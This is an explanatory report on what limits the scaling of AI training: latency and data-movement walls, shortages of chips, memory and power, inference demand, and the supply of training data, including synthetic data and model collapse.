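Developers have gained more from using more chips than from using faster ones. The original transformer was trained on eight GPUs in 12 hours, whereas Meta used about 16,000 GPUs for two months to train Llama 3.1 405B. All these chips have to work on the same model at once. Each training step involves processing a batch of text, calculating how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error, and applying the adjustments.

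Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide this work. They differ mainly in what the chips have to exchange.

| Method | What each chip or group handles | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the batch | Proposed adjustments, once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | Results, wherever one group of layers ends and the next begins |
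| Tensor parallelism | Part of the matrices in each layer | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model | Inputs and results, in every layer |

Falcon-180B's training combined the first three methods. It used 64 copies of the model, each divided into eight groups of layers, with every layer split across eight chips, for 4,096 chips in all. Combining methods keeps traffic down because the number of chips is the product of 64, eight and eight, while the traffic from each method grows at most in proportion to its own number.

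More chips can shorten a step, but no method allows the steps themselves to overlap, because each step calculates its adjustments for the parameters that the previous step produced. Within a step, each layer also needs the output of the layer before it.

The number of steps is the number of tokens in the training data divided by the number in each batch. A developer can therefore cut the number of steps by using larger batches, up to a point. A batch is a sample, and the adjustments calculated from it are a noisy estimate of the best ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

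progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

When the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. When the two are equal, a step achieves half of the maximum progress, and doubling the batch raises this only to two thirds, so the developer uses twice the compute for a third more progress. Researchers call the batch size at which the two are equal the critical batch size. It grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect.

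### Where data movement and delay become limits

As developers spread a training run over more chips, each chip gets smaller pieces of every matrix, until it spends most of its time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this for three-month runs, searching for the best way to divide the work at each scale. They considered training efficient if chips ran at no less than 80% of the speed that one chip can sustain by itself.

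For H100s, that point came at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Such a run would need around six million H100s at 40% of peak speed, and would be about 40 times as large as Grok 4's. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach this size a little over two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, or four years after it if growth were 2.5-fold a year. The older A100 had a slightly higher limit, 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100 improved on its arithmetic speed more than on its memory and network connections.

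Passing this limit makes training more expensive without making it impossible. In a typical case, ten times as many chips would still do about five times as much work. Delay, or latency, sets a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Each matrix multiplication, together with the communication after it, takes at least about 9 microseconds, however small the pieces. In a model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer, a forward and a backward pass involve 480 in sequence, or about 4.3 milliseconds. The rest follows by arithmetic:

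- Three months, or 7.8 million seconds, is enough for about 1.8 billion steps.
- At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 7.2 × 10^15 tokens.
- With 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from the Chinchilla study, that is enough for a model with about 360 trillion parameters.
- Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch AI rounds this to 2 × 10^31. No number of extra chips would allow a larger run in the same time.

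These limits are very sensitive to the assumptions, because the number of tokens also determines the size of the model. Halving the delay or doubling the batch size doubles both the tokens and the model size, which allows four times the compute. The table shows how other assumptions change the point at which efficiency begins to fall for H100s.

| Assumption | Efficient up to about |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers and network | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
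| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| Nvidia's fastest links (NVLink) between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both of these | 5 × 10^31 |
| Standard hardware, batch size growing as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Standard hardware, batch size growing as DeepSeek reported in 2024 | 3 × 10^33 |

Hardware would have to improve in several ways at once, and Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure since 2017. Larger batches look more promising. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters and that the number of layers grows at nearly the same rate, so the two effects roughly cancel out. There is little evidence for either assumption. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek figure rather optimistic, partly because many of the models it is based on were trained on more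 data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

Developers often train on extra data to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but this lowers the limit on the size of a training run. With 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 and the same number of layers, the latency wall would still allow 7.2 × 10^15 tokens, but the model would be a tenth the size, so the largest possible run would be ten times smaller.

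The simulation also ignores chip failures, which makes it somewhat optimistic. But it only covers chips up to the H100, with NVLink joining eight of them. Nvidia has since sold systems in which NVLink joins 72, a step towards the third row of the table. Given these uncertainties, the 2 × 10^28 figure suggests only that efficiency could start to suffer within a few years. The 2 × 10^31 limit is distant, and developers may never test it. At 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

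### Several sites and longer episodes

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run between data centres, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model. Data parallelism suits split runs best because the sites exchange adjustments only once per step. In a 2024 forecast of AI scaling to 2030, Epoch AI considered sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel the loop, and averaging the adjustments takes two circuits, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could include about 240 million steps.

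With batches of 60 million tokens, which Epoch AI says is the speculated maximum for GPT-4, the network could support a training run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. With the 4 million tokens used in the latency-wall calculation, it could support only about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Long distances are therefore a serious problem only if large batches don't work well.

The sites also need enough bandwidth to exchange the adjustments quickly. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending the adjustments through a single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds per step, limiting a 300-day run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But developers can connect sites through many switches at once. Epoch AI expected enough bandwidth by 2030 for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, at a modest cost compared with the chips. Multi-site training thus looks feasible for runs much larger than current ones, though it doesn't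 reduce the delays between layers at each site.

Delay affects reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, in a different way. After the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the system adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. During each attempt, called an episode, the model writes one token at a time, and each token needs a full pass through the layers. With the delays and the 120 layers assumed above, a token takes at least 2.2 milliseconds, so an episode of a million tokens takes at least 36 minutes. Drafting several tokens at once can shorten an episode, but running software or waiting for tests lengthens it.

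If every step had to wait for an hour-long episode, a three-month run would have only about 2,200 steps, compared with millions in ordinary pretraining. Developers can run more episodes in parallel, but this makes each batch larger without adding steps. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, suggests that slow episodes on older hardware lead to larger batches and fewer steps in the few months available. Developers can also adjust the parameters while long episodes are still running, though the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

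There is little public evidence on how much efficiency either method loses. The problem should grow as developers train models on longer tasks. If an episode lasted a day and each step had to wait for the previous one, there would be time for only about 90 steps in three months. Faster memory and shorter delays would help directly, even in runs far too small to approach the latency wall.

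## Shortages of chips, memory and electricity

Reaching the latency wall would take a training run tens of thousands of times larger than the largest known one. Developers are likely to run short of chips, or of electricity to power them, long before that.

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that electricity for data centres was the most common constraint on these companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production took its place in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". Shortages that come and go can slow growth without stopping it. How long each one lasts depends mostly on how quickly suppliers can expand the stage of production that has run short.

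### From the chip factory to the data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but have them manufactured by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features.

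High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive part of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the dies in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's main packaging method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The finished chips go into servers with ordinary processors, networking equipment and conventional memory, and the servers go into a building with cooling and a power supply.

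Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping. Installation takes roughly another three months, so a chip starts work about seven months after TSMC makes its die. Adding capacity usually takes much longer.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | TSMC | Two to four years for a new factory, sometimes longer |
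| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years, with new capacity due in 2028 |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC, with some from ASE, Amkor and Intel | Up to eight months for tools alone |
| Data-centre site | Many builders | Under two years for the largest sites |
| Gas or solar power plant | Many builders | Under two years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | Grid operators | About five years |
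| Long-distance power line | Utilities | About ten years |

The electricity figures are Epoch AI's for the United States in 2024. The figure for packaging tools is from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which reports that suppliers used to deliver the tools in three to six months. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

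A shortage at one stage can also cause a later shortage at another. CNAS points out that a company expecting to lack electricity will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. If electricity then becomes easier to get, the chip factories the company needs may be several years away.

### A forecast from 2024

In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimated the electricity and chips such a run would need, then how much of each a single developer could obtain.

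The electricity calculation starts from the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama. Each needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. It also expected developers to double efficiency again by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and to let runs last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed 24-fold. Even with these savings, the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

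Epoch AI assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, slightly more than it needed.

The run would also need chips with the combined computing power of almost 20 million H100s. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to equal about 100 million H100s. Based on manufacturers' plans for packaging and memory, Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year. In its middle projection, there would be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, within a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30.

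Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. The forecast covered only technical feasibility, not whether investors would pay for such runs.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

Chip supply is ahead of the forecast. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, so about 13.5 million of these were bought in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, as they have in each recent year, companies will buy another 34 million and the total will reach about 54 million. Even if annual sales then stopped growing, the total would pass 100 million in 2028.

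AI's power capacity has also grown faster than forecast. Epoch AI had expected capacity in North America to grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which would have made it about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. By then AI data centres worldwide had tens of gigawatts, and North America would have exceeded the forecast with half of that. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW, up from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

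Training runs are harder to check because developers publish little about them. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 400 times as large as Grok 4's in 2025. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 would take growth of about threefold a year. At the fivefold rate of recent years, developers would reach it in spring 2029. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, they would reach it around the start of 2032, about a year late.

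Epoch AI was right that electricity would be the first constraint, but it underestimated the demand for processor dies. In 2024, when AI chips used only about 5% of the capacity of one of TSMC's advanced processes, Epoch AI thought die production was unlikely to become the main limit, but two years later it is one of the tightest limits.

### How fast supply is growing

New AI computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT. It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrive in volume. Sales of Google's chips suggest the opposite. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with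 twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

A leading developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of all those sold. If OpenAI kept up that pace while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would rise 1.6-fold a year, and it would own the whole stock after about five years. It would have to slow down sooner because its rivals are also expanding. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

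Computing power at the largest single data centre has grown even faster than chip sales. Since August 2024 it has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate is based on ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect its uncertainties, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

That growth is now pausing. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee owned by SpaceX's AI business, to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and it expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites with about 3.5 million each should then bring the largest site's computing power roughly back to trend. The pause needn't slow training much. At 40% of peak speed, 1.1 million H100s could perform nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about eight times the compute used for Grok 4. Developers can also link several sites.

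### From packaging to dies and memory

In 2025 packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced dies, according to Epoch AI. They could get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but other buyers had little packaging or HBM to give up.

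Packaging has been the easier of the two to expand. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports industry estimates of over 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導* reports that DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects customers to need an average of 180,000 a month in 2027. If TSMC reaches its target early enough in 2027, packaging should stop being the main constraint. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still in short supply, as were TSMC's two most advanced processes.

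Dies became scarce partly because the large chip designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all began adopting TSMC's 3-nanometre process for their newest chips at the same time. ("3-nanometre" is the name of the generation and no longer matches the size of any part of the transistor.) CNAS reports that TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year it was using near or above 100%. Use can exceed 100% because TSMC can delay maintenance and run machines beyond their planned output.

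The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. AI companies can still get more chips by outbidding other industries. If TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphones, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. But once AI uses 86% of the output, taking the rest would increase its supply by only about 16%.

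TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis expected the shortage to last at least two years. Chip designers could use older manufacturing processes in the meantime, though each chip would then do less work for the same electricity.

Memory will probably stay scarce for longer. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If manufacturers move 10% of their wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, the supply for phones and computers falls by 10% of the industry's former output, while the supply for AI rises by only about 3% of it. Each generation of AI chips also uses more HBM than the last.

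In its outlook of 2 December 2026, the market research firm IDC expects no relief from the memory shortage before the second half of 2028. Long-term contracts and AI orders take up about half of memory manufacturers' available capacity, Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports. IDC forecasts that the average price of a smartphone will rise 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, and that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. In August, it had expected phone prices to rise only about 7% in 2027, so the shortage is turning out worse than IDC predicted then.

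So far, AI companies have fared better in the memory shortage than phone makers. Manufacturers earn higher margins from AI and server customers, so IDC expects those customers to get most of the new capacity in 2028 as well. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* reports that some cloud providers have already secured supplies until 2030 or 2031. But half of the capacity is already committed to AI, so taking all the rest would only about double AI's supply, which is less than a year's growth at the recent rate.

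### National electricity supply and local connections

The United States has enough electricity for AI to keep growing until 2030. A study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that AI data centres could plausibly need over 50 GW in the United States by 2030, and over 100 GW worldwide. Fifty gigawatts is about 4% of the roughly 1,200 GW of generating capacity the United States had in 2024. In the 2000s, the country added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year.

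Building power plants is also cheap compared with buying chips. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs. It expected this figure to double by 2030 because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient. More recently, price and energy efficiency have improved at about the same rate, so the figure may stay closer to 20%.

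Getting several gigawatts to one place is much harder. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. In 2024, the nearly 300 data centres in northern Virginia, the biggest US cluster, had connections for a total of 5 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site in November at just over 1 GW, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

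The range of 4 to 16 GW assumes that training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year. Better chips and longer runs offset part of this, so power use grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI didn't examine in detail whether utilities could supply that much. A prolonged chip shortage would remove much of the electricity problem. If it held growth in training compute to 2.5-fold a year, with chips 40% more efficient and runs 15% longer each year, power use would grow about 1.55-fold a year. The largest runs used about 100 MW when the study came out, so a 2030 run would need only about 1 GW, which several sites could supply today.

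Developers can avoid the grid's longest delays by generating power on site. A gas or solar plant that serves only a data centre doesn't have to wait years for a grid connection, and it needs no long-distance power line, though a gas plant may need a pipeline. Existing plants have little capacity to spare. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre, but two utilities challenged the deal, saying it avoided shared grid costs.

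Developers have built quickly despite these obstacles. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. On that trend, a site would reach 5 GW in autumn 2028, a capacity Epoch AI had considered the upper end of what a single site could have by 2030.

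Local opposition is harder to overcome with engineering. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks campaigns against American data centres, counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition by March 2025. Opponents had blocked only $18 billion of that outright. The project counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed over the next three months.

These are large sums even compared with the nearly $700 billion that five technology companies planned to invest in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. But the effect on computing power is smaller than the totals suggest, because a company that loses one site can usually send its chips to another, which may be abroad. Opposition would become a more serious limit if whole states or countries refused new data centres.

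### Serving users or training models

Developers also have to divide their chips between training and inference. The study with EPRI estimated that training, experiments and inference each account for roughly a third of AI's electricity use. If demand from users grows faster than the supply of chips, a developer must raise prices, limit usage or take chips away from research.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how close such a squeeze might be. It models the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which had about 40% of the world's AI computing power, as if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It works out how long the chips would spend calculating and moving data, then adjusts the results to match 111 real tests.

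The number of tokens the chips can generate depends heavily on the length of the input. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000, which is typical of AI agents that write software, they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. The supply of tokens for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is much harder to estimate. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, as had an estimate of the number processed by all providers. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI extrapolated from reported usage at Meta and Apple to all software engineers worldwide who use AI every day, which gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

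If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold a year. If supply starts at 6 billion tokens a second and demand at 4 billion, demand would catch up in less than five months. If supply starts at 20 billion and demand at 200 million, it would take over four years. With the longest inputs, the higher estimate of demand already exceeded supply. The estimate is therefore much better evidence that demand is growing faster than supply than it is of when a shortage would begin.

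The growth rate of demand is also uncertain. Epoch AI doesn't know how large the models behind these tokens are, and a tenfold rise in tokens from small models needs far less computing power than the same rise from large ones. Price changes also affected demand. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to provide the same level of ability, which lets users switch to smaller models but also makes new uses worthwhile.

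In November Epoch AI reported that capacity for serving AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Its new measure of capacity also counts memory and the links between chips, which matter more than computing power for serving agents. If supply continues to grow 4.6-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold.

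Computing power already seemed scarce in early 2026. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours in March.

This competition would probably delay training. If inference grew from a third of a developer's computing power to two thirds, the amount left for training and experiments would fall by half. If the developer's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would make up the loss in about nine months. After that, inference could take at most the remaining third of the computing power.

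### Delays and ceilings

Packaging shortages last months to a couple of years, because TSMC has expanded capacity quickly once its tools arrive. Electricity shortages last about as long where a developer can build its own power plant or choose another site. Shortages of dies and memory last longer because easing them requires new factories, which manufacturers have good reason to be cautious about building. More than 20 companies made memory on a significant scale in the 1990s, and repeated cycles of overbuilding left three main ones. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had begun, so the factories that would have eased the shortage in 2026 don't exist.

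Production of dies and memory could also limit growth. AI chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year partly because AI took capacity from other industries. Once AI uses most of the advanced capacity, the supply of AI computing power can grow only through new factories and better chips. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew about 8% a year between 2014 and 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that this could rise to 27% if TSMC increased its investment by 50% every year. Epoch AI also estimates that the speed of each AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continued, 27% annual growth in wafer capacity would let computing power grow about twofold a year. This figure is somewhat generous, because some of the gain in speed comes from putting more silicon in each chip, which uses more wafer capacity.

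Memory could hold growth below that rate, because the amount of data that fits on a wafer has barely increased over the past decade. Designers can partly compensate by building models that need less memory. Kimi K2.6, for example, stores a compressed record of the text it has read, which greatly reduces the data that chips must move. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

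TSMC may expand faster than it has before. By July 2026, it expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. Most of the resulting capacity will arrive too late to help in 2027, and TSMC will keep investing at that pace only if it believes demand for AI will last.

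## Limits on training data

Extra chips improve pretraining only if developers also have enough text to train on. A common form of the scaling law shows why:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training data. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers fit the other constants to many training runs. If a developer enlarges the model without adding data, the middle term shrinks but the last term stays the same, so beyond some size, adding parameters barely reduces the error.

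Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A training run of 10^28 FLOP would use 20 times as much compute as Grok 4's and would need roughly 183 trillion tokens for a model with about 9 trillion parameters. Developers would reach that amount of compute around mid-2027 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, or in autumn 2028 if it grew 2.5-fold.

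Because compute rises with the square of the amount of training data, fivefold annual growth in compute requires data to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

Developers who want smaller, cheaper models use even more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Kili Technology, a data company, reports that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on over 32 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so training took roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would use fewer than 6 trillion tokens under the formula above.

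### How much text people have written

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in each figure, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

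Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted their estimate for text quality and repeated training. Experiments with filtering suggested that developers could use 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the researchers estimated was worth up to five times as much data. They arrived at an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

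The forecast of when a single training run would use all the available text combined two projections. One extended the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other calculated the size of future training sets from expected training compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The median date was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter, the date would be about a year earlier.

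The first version of this forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, and that some repetition of training data did little harm. The estimated stock rose about thirtyfold, mostly because developers had learned to use text that already existed.

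### Training sets since the forecast

Developers don't appear to have used up the stock of training data yet. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of open models last updated in February 2026, lists Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, at 15.6 trillion tokens. The largest training set on the list is the 40 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, followed by 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3.1, the largest would have exceeded 60 trillion tokens by February 2026.

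The largest known training set has 40 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of the estimated effective stock, which counts repeated text several times. Without repetition, the usable web contains about 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens, so that training set may equal between a fifth and four fifths of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets.

Elon Musk has claimed that developers have exhausted all human data, which OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes. Forethought takes the more moderate view that shortages of good text have already somewhat reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs. It thinks AI would have progressed faster in 2025 with more internet text, although reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

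### Getting more out of the same text

The cheapest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what this is worth. If a model reads U tokens once and then R more times, their formula is

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

with R* about 15. Four passes over the text are worth about 3.7 times as much data as one pass, 16 passes about 10.5 times, and 40 passes about 15 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens.

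Later results are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues found that after too many passes the error starts to rise, because the model fits the quirks of its training text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that repetition is worth less for larger models. Their formula gives an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest they trained. For the 9-trillion-parameter model in the example above, it would give about 0.08, so repetition would add only about 8% to the data.

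That last figure may well be too pessimistic, because it extends the formula to a model 15,000 times larger than any in the experiment. For the 8.7-billion-parameter test, the newer formula puts the value of four passes at only 2.7 times that of one pass, while the older formula, which closely matched the measured results, puts it at 3.7 times. Still, if repetition adds little for frontier models, the estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens is several times too high.

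Developers with plenty of compute can also get more out of each pass over their data. Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens of web text. They penalized large parameter values much more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute. In a test on mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one trained in the usual way on 73 billion. The web experiment used about a millionth of the data that a run of 10^28 FLOP would need, so the gain at that scale is unknown.

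Filtering raises the average quality of the training text but leaves less of it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helps mainly when the original text is noisy, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites evidence that the benefit depends on the compute budget. A small training run can rely on the best text alone, but a large one would have to repeat that text many times. Muennighoff and colleagues found a clearer gain from mixing in Python code, which could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

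If none of this worked, developers could still train larger models on the same amount of data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

### Images, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues counted each image, and each second of video, as 30 tokens. By that count, the web holds about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, before any filtering. They didn't think this was enough to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI suggested in its 2024 forecast that images, video and audio together might triple the data available. Since training compute rises with the square of data, three times the data would support a training run with nine times the compute, or about 16 months of growth at fivefold a year.

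Both estimates count tokens, not how much models learn from them. Some evidence suggests that text and other kinds of data make each other more useful for training when developers mix them evenly, but no one has measured how many pages of text an hour of video is equivalent to. Developers are using visual data on a large scale anyway. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text, on top of the 15.5 trillion it had used for Kimi K2.

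Private messages and closed social platforms each contain about a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using all of this data would delay a shortage of training data by only about a year and a half. Using it would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies hold the data.

### Text written by models

Models can write text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers already train models on large amounts of this text, called synthetic data. According to the tracker, it made up over 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large and 5.5 trillion of the 10 trillion used to train Microsoft's Phi-4. Meta used none to pretrain Llama 3.1.

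Much of this text consists of web pages that a model has rewritten in a clearer style. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which rewriting made training about three times as fast, and another in which a mix with about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. In their own experiments the benefit shrank quickly as models grew, and they predict that rewriting will do little for models with 7 billion parameters or more. However, their rewriting model was small and could add little that wasn't already on the page.

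A stronger model can add its own knowledge to a weaker model's training data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained partly on text from stronger open models. This is a form of distillation, so it is mainly a way to catch up with existing models.

Training each generation of models on the output of the last can also make the models worse, an effect researchers call model collapse. Each generation learns from a finite sample, which can miss rare things. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on. Over several generations, the models' text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

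A simple case shows when real data prevents collapse. Suppose each model has to learn only the average of some quantity, and each sample has a random error with variance v.

- If each generation learns only from the previous one's output, the errors add up. After k generations the variance is k × v, and it keeps growing.
- If developers keep the original human data and add each new sample to it, the kth sample makes up only 1/k of the total and adds v/k² to the variance. The total never exceeds 1.64v.
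- If developers replace the data each time but include a share f of fresh human data, the variance settles at v/(1 − (1 − f)²). That is 5.3v with 10% human data and 1.33v with 50%.

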